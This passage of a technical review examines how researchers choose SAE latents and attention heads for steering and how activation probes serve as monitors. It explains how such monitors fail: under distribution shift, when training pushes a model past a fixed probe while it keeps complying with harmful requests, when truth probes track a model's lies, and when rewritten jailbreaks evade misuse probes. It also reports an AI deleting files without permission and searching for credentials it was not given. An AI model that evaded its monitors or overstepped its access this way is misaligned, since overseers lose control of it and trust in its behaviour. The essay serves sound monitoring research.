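Researchers often choose a latent for steering by looking at the text that activates it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) compared this text with the latent's effect on the output. They applied the logit lens to each latent's direction and kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens. A latent's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear on this list.

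For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the latent. They then took the listed token that the model ranked highest and calculated

(1 − r/V)·p

where r is the token's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is this quantity after the push minus its value before. It takes about one run of the model per latent, and a score near 1 means that a listed token has become almost certain.

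In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and few latents scored high on both. One latent with an input score of 0.82 responded to the word "primary". Moderate steering with it had little effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Another latent had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced readable sentences about hair.

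Arad and colleagues then discarded latents with low output scores. At the strictest cut-off, the average number of listed tokens per steered text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while discarding random latents made no significant difference. Filtering also helped within the later layers, so the score does more than identify a good layer. But some improvement was to be expected, because the output score and the measure of success are both based on the same 20 tokens.

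AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. A language model judges whether the generated text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. Filtering raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The "2–3x" improvement in the paper's abstract compares the filtered scores with AxBench's published results for SAEs, which were lower than Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered results. AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so discarding a latent removes its concept from the average. The filter therefore helps predict which latents will fail, but it doesn't find better latents for the concepts it drops.

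### Correlate, then intervene

CorrSteer, a method from Cho and colleagues, selects candidate latents by their correlation with correct answers and then tests them by steering. It scales each selected latent's direction by the latent's average activation on the examples the model answered correctly, and adds the result from the last prompt token onwards. One version uses a single latent, another uses one from each layer, and a third keeps only those that improve performance over the unsteered model in validation.

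On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Gemma-2-2B scored 52.2% without steering. Steering with a single latent raised this to 53.0%, one latent per layer to 55.5%, and the pruned set to 54.7%. The unpruned set did better than the pruned one on five of eight benchmarks, though several of the differences were small. One possible reason is that testing latents separately can discard one that helps only in combination with others. Steering with one latent per layer also reduced average accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 54% to 40%, and the results varied widely between runs.

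As a control, Cho and colleagues steered with the same number of random latents, and MMLU accuracy fell to 6.3%. They describe this as comparable to chance, but guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the random latents had evidently stopped the model from giving valid answers. The control shows that steering with an arbitrary set can ruin the output, but not how much a perturbation of similar size would have achieved if it had left the output intact.

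Much of the improvement may also come from the model giving a valid answer letter more often. In one run, steering raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.3%, while restricting the unsteered model to the letters A, B, C and D raised it to 55.4%. Many of the selected latents responded to punctuation or code. When Cho and colleagues removed those, the rest kept 89% of the average gain, so latents labeled as formatting didn't produce most of it. But latents with medical or mathematical labels could still make a valid letter more likely. Steering with these latents gave an average accuracy of 55.1%, no higher than the 55.4% from restricting the answer letters.

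### Attention heads for long responses

Selecting by effect is harder when the behaviour extends over a whole response and no single token can serve as the output measure. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, used pairs of prompts such as a question to answer in prose and the same question to answer in verse. They recorded the model's response to each. They then ran the prose prompt, patched one attention head with its output from the verse prompt, and scored the head by

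log p(verse response) − log p(prose response)

High-scoring heads make the recorded verse response more likely relative to the prose one. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues selected the highest-scoring heads and steered them together. They tested refusal, sycophancy and verse in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, and counted a response as successful only if another model gave it the highest rating for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency.

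| How they chose the heads | Average success |
|---|---|
| Patching | 40% |
| Gradient approximation to patching | 40% |
| Accuracy of linear probes | 34% |
| Random choice | 27% |
| Effect of zeroing the head | 26% |

The averages cover many steering strengths and numbers of heads, so they understate what the best settings achieved. Choosing heads by patching worked better overall than choosing them with probes, but choosing them by zeroing, which also measures an effect, worked no better than choosing at random. Zeroing tests whether the model depends on a head's current output, whereas steering requires a head that can introduce a different behaviour. Selection by effect is most useful when the intervention used to select heads resembles the one researchers plan to apply.

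Even then, the result depended on the steering method. For verse in SOLAR-10.7B, adding a difference of means succeeded 46% of the time on heads chosen by patching and 15% on heads chosen by probes. Replacing the heads' outputs with an average succeeded 13% of the time on the patching heads and 33% on the probe heads. On the original sycophancy prompts, steering a random 3% of heads could succeed every time, so success on those prompts is weak evidence of which heads the model normally uses. *COMPASS* (2026), which steers models towards correct reasoning, similarly reports that correctness can be decoded from several heads but only a few change the answer.

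The main comparison used the same 50 pairs of prompts to choose the heads, build the steering vectors and measure success. On different datasets, the best settings succeeded 10–30% of the time for sycophancy, 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse.

### Six ways to choose ten latents

In most of their comparison, Guo and colleagues selected latents and tested them on different prompts. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, they chose up to ten latents using four-fifths of the prompts and ablated them together on the rest, rotating which fifth they held out. The exception was FDFI, the importance score described earlier, for which they used separate selection data. Their attribution rule selected the set with the largest total attribution in either direction, which prevents opposite effects from cancelling. The effects in the table are changes in the answer's log-probability, in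 standard deviations.

| Selection rule | Average size of the effect | Combinations in which attribution had a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 1.07 | – |
| FDFI | 0.58 | 23 of 28 |
| Difference of means | 0.35 | 24 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.14 | 28 of 28 |
| Correlation | 0.12 | 28 of 28 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.01 | 28 of 28 |

All the predictive rules used the model's own output as the label instead of a property of the input, which should have favoured them. Selecting by probe coefficient still produced latents with almost no effect, probably because those latents were rarely active on the held-out prompts. Attribution outperformed correlation, rank tests and probe coefficients even after adjusting for the size of the edit.

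The evidence against the other two rules is weaker. Attribution did worse than FDFI on Gemma-2-2B, and its overall advantage over FDFI was not statistically clear once the analysis allowed for differences between tasks. Its advantage over the difference of means was not statistically significant after correction for five comparisons. Gemma-2-9B also had much larger effects than the other models, so it dominates the averages.

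Guo and colleagues designed this comparison after seeing their main results and included no random sets. They also scored every set on the output that the attribution set was chosen to change. The held-out prompts rule out simple overfitting, but a better score for attribution shows only that it finds latents with large effects on that output. Those effects need not favor the correct answer. On the prompt about the language spoken in Turkey, ablating the ten latents chosen by attribution raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.457, so together they had been making the correct answer less likely.

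Attribution was also less reliable for larger pushes. Among latents that FDFI had already selected, it identified the one with the strongest steering response per unit of push in all 28 combinations when the push was small, in 16 when the push matched the latent's maximum activation, and in only 5 when the push was five times that size. Random choice would have succeeded in about 3.

### What selection by effect can miss

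Measuring effects directly can take a lot of compute. Ablating each of 16,384 latents separately on 1,600 statements would take about 26 million runs of the model. Gradients and correlations take far less compute, so it is practical to use one of them to choose candidate latents and intervene only on those. However, any latent wrongly excluded in the first step will never be tested by intervention.

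A set chosen for its effect on one output measure may be unnecessary for another. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) studied how Gemma-4-26B, a model that processes images and text, chooses between options that match an example in different ways. Patching identified three attention heads with strong effects on the choice. Zeroing them reduced the accuracy of the model's direct answers to chance, but the model was still correct 100% of the time when it reasoned in writing before answering.

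Steering that helps on one set of prompts can also hurt on another. Cho and colleagues selected latents on questions that test for social bias and used them to steer the model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy fell from 14% to 11%, whereas latents selected on MMLU raised it to nearly 20%. Testing on held-out questions from the bias benchmark would not have shown this difference.

Selection by effect can also favour latents that act on the answer token without representing the property. Suppose a latent is equally active on every statement, true or false, and adds 2 to the score for "True". Removing it flips every answer for which "True" led by less than 2, so it would rank high by effect. Researchers can detect such a latent by checking whether its activation predicts truth among statements that received the same answer. They can also ask the model to reply "Correct" or "Incorrect",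 or to say whether the statement is false. If the latent represents truth, its effect should favour whichever answer means that the statement is true. If it only promotes the word "True", its effect should disappear when that word is no longer an option, or keep favouring "True" when the question is reversed.

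## What each kind of evidence licenses for monitoring

A monitor is a probe or a set of directions that runs on a deployed model and flags cases with a particular property. Researchers disagree about what evidence a monitor needs. On one view, if it predicts the property accurately on deployment inputs, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the direction. Fadnavis and colleagues disagree, arguing that if a monitor reads a direction the model doesn't use, its confidence can be high even after the model's computation has changed.

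Both views leave out something that matters in practice, which is why the direction predicts the behaviour in the first place.

### Cause, effect or common cause

A direction can predict a behaviour from three causal positions.

- **Cause.** Variation along the direction contributes to the behaviour, as h2 contributes to the answer in the three-number model.
- **Effect.** The behaviour changes the activation along the direction. For example, once a model has written a false sentence, its activations at later tokens may register that the sentence was false.
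- **Common cause.** Something else influences both the direction and the behaviour. In the three-number model, z determines h1 and usually determines the answer through h2, so h1 predicts the answer without affecting it.

| Position | Result of ablating the direction | What makes the monitor miss cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Less of the behaviour | The model produces the behaviour by another route |
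| Effect | No change | The behaviour stops leaving this trace |
| Common cause | No change | The shared cause stops determining the behaviour |

Ablating or patching a direction can show that it causes a behaviour, but these tests can't distinguish a direction that is an effect of the behaviour from one that only shares a cause with it, because changing either leaves the behaviour unchanged. To tell them apart, researchers can keep the prompt fixed and change the behaviour, for example by replacing the model's answer with a different one and checking whether the reading at later tokens follows the new answer. A reading at the last token of the prompt comes before the response, so it can't be an effect of the response's text, although it can be an effect of something an earlier layer computed.

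A direction that the model doesn't use can therefore be a good monitor. If the behaviour changes the activation along that direction, the monitor will detect the behaviour whatever caused it, which a monitor on one of the causes can't do. But it may detect the behaviour only after the model has acted.

### Two monitors that stop working

Suppose researchers want to detect when a model writes working attack code, and they use a direction that tracks whether a conversation is about network security. They test it on 1,000 responses, half of them about network security. The model writes such code in 475 of those 500 and in 25 of the other 500. A monitor that flags every conversation about network security is right about 475 responses with such code and 475 without it, so its accuracy is 95%.

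After deployment, the mix of requests changes. More people ask how to defend a network, and more attacks appear in conversations about other topics, until the behaviour occurs in half of the responses on each side. The monitor is now correct on 500 of every 1,000 responses, 250 from each side, which is no better than guessing. The direction still tracks the topic perfectly, and the monitor would still score 95% on new test examples from the original source.

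In this example, ablation would have given a warning before deployment, because removing the direction would not have reduced the behaviour. But suppose another direction does cause the behaviour, through one of two routes. Of 1,000 cases, 950 come through this route and 50 through the other. A monitor on the direction catches the 950, so its recall (the share of real cases it flags) is 95%. Ablating the direction removes the same 950 cases, so it passes the causal test. If the second route's share then grows from 5% to 40%, perhaps because of further training, the monitor catches only 600 of every 1,000 cases and its recall falls to 60%. Reviewing the flagged cases would not reveal the problem, because every one of them is still genuine.

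Causal evidence is especially useful when someone is trying to evade the monitor. If the model can't produce the behaviour without the direction, any input that hides the signal also prevents the behaviour. But this holds only if the direction is necessary for every route by which the model can produce the behaviour, and ablating it on ordinary prompts tests only the routes those prompts use.

### Misuse probes for Gemini

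*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt. The label describes the request, which causes the activations. The probes could still be responding to something that merely accompanies attacks, such as security vocabulary. But whether Gemini goes on to use the information in those activations doesn't affect whether the request is an attack.

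Kramár and colleagues judged the probes by their error rates on labelled prompts, which is correlational validation. They kept the training, validation and test prompts separate, and made every test set differ from the training data in some way. For example, the long-context prompts surround a request with code repositories and can reach about a million tokens, although the main probes were trained only on short prompts. Other test sets contain conversations that become malicious over several turns, known jailbreaks (ways of altering a request to get past safeguards), and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story.

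They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation data. They used the same data to set the score above which a probe flags a prompt, weighting the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, because attacks are rare and false alarms affect legitimate users.

The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is given each prompt and instructed to classify it. The linear probe averages its score over all tokens. The attention probe uses a weighted average whose weights depend on the activations. The rolling probe computes weighted averages of this kind over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. The attention and rolling probes first pass each activation through a small neural network, so neither reads a single direction.

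| | Linear probe | Attention probe | Rolling probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
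| Short coding requests | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long coding requests | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The linear probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. Much of this difference comes from averaging scores across tokens. A 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so even a very high score on the request hardly changes the average. Using the single highest score instead can cause false alarms, because every additional token is another chance for one. One probe of this kind missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

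More varied training data also helped. When Kramár and colleagues included long prompts in training, an attention probe missed 1.3% of long attacks instead of 87.9%, although training cost 22 times as much. Neither remedy required finding out what Gemini does with the information. For this kind of label, the results support the view that a monitor only needs to predict, provided that researchers test it under deployment conditions, because an estimate from short prompts alone would have been badly wrong.

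The results are less encouraging against people who adapt their requests. The rolling probe missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. One version of the rolling probe had a weighted test error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although they write that it outperforms all the language models they tested. Their comparison of probe designs is probably slightly optimistic, because they used test results to decide which design to study further.

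When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 long requests is an attack. Out of 100,000 requests, the rolling probe would catch about 97 of the 100 attacks and flag about 1,230 harmless requests, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. This is a reason to use a probe as a first filter. When the probe passed its uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower test error than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

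### A truth probe fitted only where the model complied

Researchers have also proposed truth probes as monitors for deception. If the probe's output indicates that the true answer is 1 but the model answers 0, the monitor flags a possible lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a way this can fail even when the probe is accurate on held-out examples.

In the experiment, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. On each trial, the prompt also assigns a random letter to each value, and the model replies with a letter. A probe for the value therefore can't succeed by detecting which letter the model is about to produce.

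Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on allies, where the model is supposed to comply. On those trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so the training labels would be identical for a truth probe and a probe for the prescribed answer. The two are one probe with two names. With rivals, the labels are always opposite. If the probe's AUC for the truth is a, its AUC for the prescribed answer must be

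1 − a

An AUC near 0 for the truth therefore means that the probe ranks the trials almost perfectly in reverse, so the activations still carry the information.

The table gives AUCs for the true bit at the final layer, on rival trials not used to train the probes. The mixed probe was trained on both ally and rival trials. "Reward-trained" models learned the game through reinforcement learning, while "instructed" models were prompted to deceive rivals.

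| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-only probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained, average of three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, same answer to every rival | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained, same answer to every rival | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

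For the first three models, the ally-only probe's output would usually match the lie, so a monitor based on it would fail to flag the lie. The last two models learned to give rivals one fixed value regardless of the bit, and their ally-only probes still mostly tracked the truth. Training on allies alone therefore didn't determine whether a probe would track the truth or what the model said, and which one it tracked was associated with how the model behaved towards rivals.

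The mixed probe had the advantage of about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials. The comparison shows that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. Someone monitoring a model that hasn't yet been caught deceiving may have no labelled lies for a mixed training set. In that case, the choice of layer may help. The ally-only probe was still perfect at some earlier layers in the models with reversed readings that Jayabahu plotted layer by layer.

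Jayabahu tested whether the problem depends on a copied bit by making the model work out the bit from a comparison of two quantities. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe performed at chance through layer 16 and reached an AUC of 1.000 later, whereas it could decode a stated bit by layer 4. This difference is evidence that the probe was decoding a computed result. In a repeat run of this version, the ally-only probe's AUC fell only to 0.374, and the model deceived rivals only about half the time. The near-total reversal may therefore be specific to simple tasks and reliable deceivers.

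### The better monitor had less effect

Jayabahu also steered Gemma along the mixed probe's direction, but steering vectors of up to 8.6% of the typical activation norm had no clear effect. The reward-trained model still lied to rivals every time, and the instructed model told them the truth on 21–23% of trials, compared with about 20% without steering.

Larger pushes complicate that result. On the reward-trained Gemma, even pushes 1.35 times as long as a typical activation made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. On the instructed model, in trials where the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% with pushes along the mixed direction and from 16% to 93% with pushes along the ally-only direction. The ally-only direction therefore had more influence on the answers, even though it failed as a truth monitor and the mixed direction succeeded.

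These effects don't show that the model computes its lies from either direction. If later layers took the bit from the mixed direction and inverted it for rivals, pushing the reading towards 1 should have made the model answer 0 more often. It generally answered 1 more often, which looks more like an overall bias towards that answer. Jayabahu likewise concludes that adding the same push on every trial can't distinguish an answer bias from real use of the bit. Removing the mixed direction doesn't settle the question either, because a probe trained after the removal could still recover the bit perfectly.

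The comparison is evidence against treating a large causal effect as a sign that a probe is good for monitoring. The ally-only probe had the wrong label, and no steering experiment on allies would have corrected it. Testing the probe on rivals revealed the problem immediately.

### Do the calendar-date tests show a blind monitor?

Fadnavis and colleagues base their case against probe monitors on the date probe and DAS subspace described earlier, where removing the probe's directions barely affected Gemma's answers but removing the subspace destroyed them. They present six further tests as evidence that a monitor can miss a change in the model's computation.

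Two of the tests depend mainly on angles. In one, seven probes for properties such as the month and the day of the week all lay within 2.8 degrees of the angle expected between the DAS subspace and random directions. In the other, a "mock deception probe", which had nothing to do with deception and predicted whether the model would be confident in its answer, was at 88.4 degrees to the subspace. But two directions at right angles can have closely related values, as h1 and h2 do in the three-number model. The mock deception probe likewise reached 66% accuracy on a balanced label despite its angle.

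A third test repeated the ablation comparison, with much the same result, but the damage from an ablation doesn't measure a monitor's errors.

Fadnavis and colleagues edited activations by adding one change inside the DAS subspace to alter the date represented there and another outside it to keep the probe's reading correct. At the strongest setting, the date in the subspace moved by 71 days, while the probe's error was 5.7 days. A random change of the same total size moved the date in the subspace by 23 days.

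There are three problems with reading this as a monitor's failure:

- **The 71 days don't describe the model's answers.** They come from matching the edited activation to the nearest date in the subspace's own coordinates. The test doesn't establish that the model gave an answer that was wrong by 71 days, or by any amount.
- **The probe's blindness was built in.** The researchers first made the probe's directions exactly perpendicular to the subspace, so a change inside the subspace couldn't affect the reading.
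- **The reading was still correct.** The probe's label is the date in the prompt, and the prompt hadn't changed. A monitor for wrong answers would need a different label.

The attack also requires direct access to the activations. Someone with that access could interfere with the monitor itself, so it would be more relevant to test whether prompts or further training can produce the same mismatch.

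In the fifth test, the probe's reading shared no measurable information with the length of the activation's component in the DAS subspace. The reading carried information about the date, but the length carried no detectable information about it, so there was no reason to expect the two to vary together. A test that used all four of the subspace's coordinates could have a different result.

The last test partly contradicts the claim. When Fadnavis and colleagues removed the DAS subspace, which destroys the model's answers, the probe's reading moved by 16.7 days on average, compared with 5.9 days (standard deviation 4.2) for random removals. It is therefore hard to call the ablation invisible to the probe, although most dates moved by less than three days and some of the response may reflect the larger amount of activation removed.

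The tests show that this probe's reading needn't follow the contents of this subspace. They don't show that the probe would miss a change in the model's behaviour, because none of them measured whether a monitor for that behaviour made more errors. It is still reasonable to worry that a probe could miss such a change. The topic example shows that an unused direction can keep its value while the behaviour changes, and the ally-only truth probe is a real monitor that failed on ordinary inputs. But that probe failed because its training data couldn't distinguish two labels, and its direction had a considerable effect on the instructed model's answers.

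### Monitors after further training

Further training may change a model's activations, the way later layers use them, or both. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) compares the model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The causal effects of individual SAE latents often changed. Researchers had difficulty finding a clear correlation between a latent's effect under steering and the change in how strongly it activated.

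The card doesn't quantify "often", but a latent that promotes cheating at one checkpoint may have a weaker or reversed effect at the next, so a higher value there needn't mean more cheating. Researchers have to repeat the intervention on the new checkpoint before making the same causal claim about it.

Using a monitor's score in training can make the monitor less reliable. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to avoid reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing it as intended). When gradients passed through the score of the probe used as a monitor, training suppressed the hacking but made the original probe substantially worse at monitoring. A linear probe refitted to the trained model recovered the signal. When no gradients passed through the score, the original probe remained largely reliable.

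*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when a model was trained against a fixed probe, its activations moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary but it kept complying with harmful requests. This is dangerous because an operator watching only the probe would have concluded that the training had worked. Updating the probe throughout training substantially reduced harmful behaviour, and a newly trained probe on the resulting models could detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as one on the original model.

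In both studies, then, a linear probe could still recover the information after the monitor failed. Fel and colleagues also describe cases in other settings where training removes a concept from a layer or leaves it readable only by a nonlinear probe, so refitting a linear probe won't always work. Refitting also requires labelled examples from the new checkpoint. The old monitor can't supply those labels, because the refit is meant to restore its reliability.

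Training can affect a monitor even when it doesn't use the monitor's score. Jayabahu followed Llama-3.1-8B through three reinforcement learning runs on the ally-and-rival game. The ally-only probe at the final layer failed as the model came to deceive nearly every rival, while probes at a middle layer kept working.

Refitting a probe on the wrong data can create a false alarm about the model. Jayabahu gave one instructed Llama-3.1-8B fourteen variants of its prompt and trained a new ally-only probe for each. The AUCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which looks as though some prompts had reversed the model's representation of the truth. A single probe trained on a reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all fourteen. For one variant, both probes were perfect on held-out allies, but on the same rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986. A fixed probe isn't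 always better. On the task where Gemma had to infer the bit, a mixed probe carried over from the simpler task fell to 0.282, while a refitted one reached 1.000. Running both the fixed and refitted probes on labelled cases helps show whether the activations have changed or only the probe has.

### The least evidence for each claim

A researcher who wants to flag cases needs different evidence from one who wants to explain them.

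| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "The monitor flags cases of this behaviour." | Error rates at the deployed threshold, on labelled cases that resemble deployment |
| "This direction helps explain the behaviour." | Changes in the behaviour when researchers ablate or patch the direction within its natural range, with controls |
| "Intervening on this direction suppresses the behaviour." | Less of the behaviour on held-out prompts under that exact intervention, with a check for side effects |
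| "The monitor is silent, so the behaviour is absent." | A low miss rate on known cases from every important route and condition, and an estimate of how common the behaviour is |
| "The monitor still works on the new checkpoint." | New error rates on labelled cases from that checkpoint |

**Flagging cases** usually requires no causal evidence, but it does when the flagged property is itself causal. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens résumés and may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it. Detecting gender accurately doesn't show whether the decision depends on it. Labeling cases for that property requires an intervention in which researchers change the applicant's gender, leave everything else the same, and see whether the model's score changes. They could then train a probe to predict those labels.

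**Explaining behaviour** also requires evidence that the direction, unlike h3, varies in ordinary use. In one example from the system card, Anthropic found that steering an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview with vectors for emotions such as "peaceful" reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions, like deleting files without permission. In unsteered transcripts, the same group of vectors was more active before destructive actions than before similar points where the model stopped to think. The agreement between intervention and observation makes it more plausible that these vectors contribute to the behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if ablating the vectors at their natural strength reduced the destructive actions.

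**Suppressing behaviour** requires testing the planned intervention at the planned strength, but it doesn't require an explanation. Anthropic steered with a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" in a case where Claude had searched for login credentials it hadn't been given. Pushing the latent down reduced the searching and led Claude to pursue the task by ordinary means, but pushing it up also reduced the searching, because Claude more often refused to continue. In some other cases, a moderate push upwards increased the unwanted action and a stronger one led to refusal. The latent might be useful for flagging risky actions, but an engineer couldn't tell from its label which way to steer.

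Side effects can be equally hard to predict from a label. In an earlier post on steering with SAE latents, Anthropic found that latents apparently related to gender bias could also significantly affect age bias. Success with one kind of intervention also doesn't guarantee success with another, as the comparison of subtracting and removing directions showed.

**Inferring absence from silence** is the most demanding use of a monitor, because it depends on the cases the monitor misses. Let p be the share of responses with the behaviour, r the monitor's recall and f its false-alarm rate. The chance that a response has the behaviour although the monitor is silent is

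(1 − r)p / [(1 − r)p + (1 − f)(1 − p)]

Suppose p is 10% and f is 1%. In the two-route example, recall was initially 95%, so the chance of the behaviour given silence would be 0.6%, down from 10%. After recall fell to 60%, that chance would be 4.3%, but the monitor would look the same to its operator.

Estimating recall requires known cases, and a small number of them leaves considerable doubt. If a monitor catches all of 100 independent cases, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. That estimate also covers only the kinds of cases in the test. In the Gemini results, the linear probe caught 86% of attacks in short prompts but less than 1% in long ones. Causal evidence can help by revealing other routes to the behaviour. If some of the behaviour remains after researchers ablate the monitored direction, they should check whether the monitor detects the remaining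 cases.

An operator can keep using an existing probe to flag cases on a new checkpoint if the probe's error rates on labelled cases from the new model are still acceptable. If they aren't, refitting the probe may fix this, but the refitted probe needs its own held-out test, including conditions in which the property and its likely substitutes disagree. For a truth probe, these are cases where the true answer differs from the answer the model is supposed to give.
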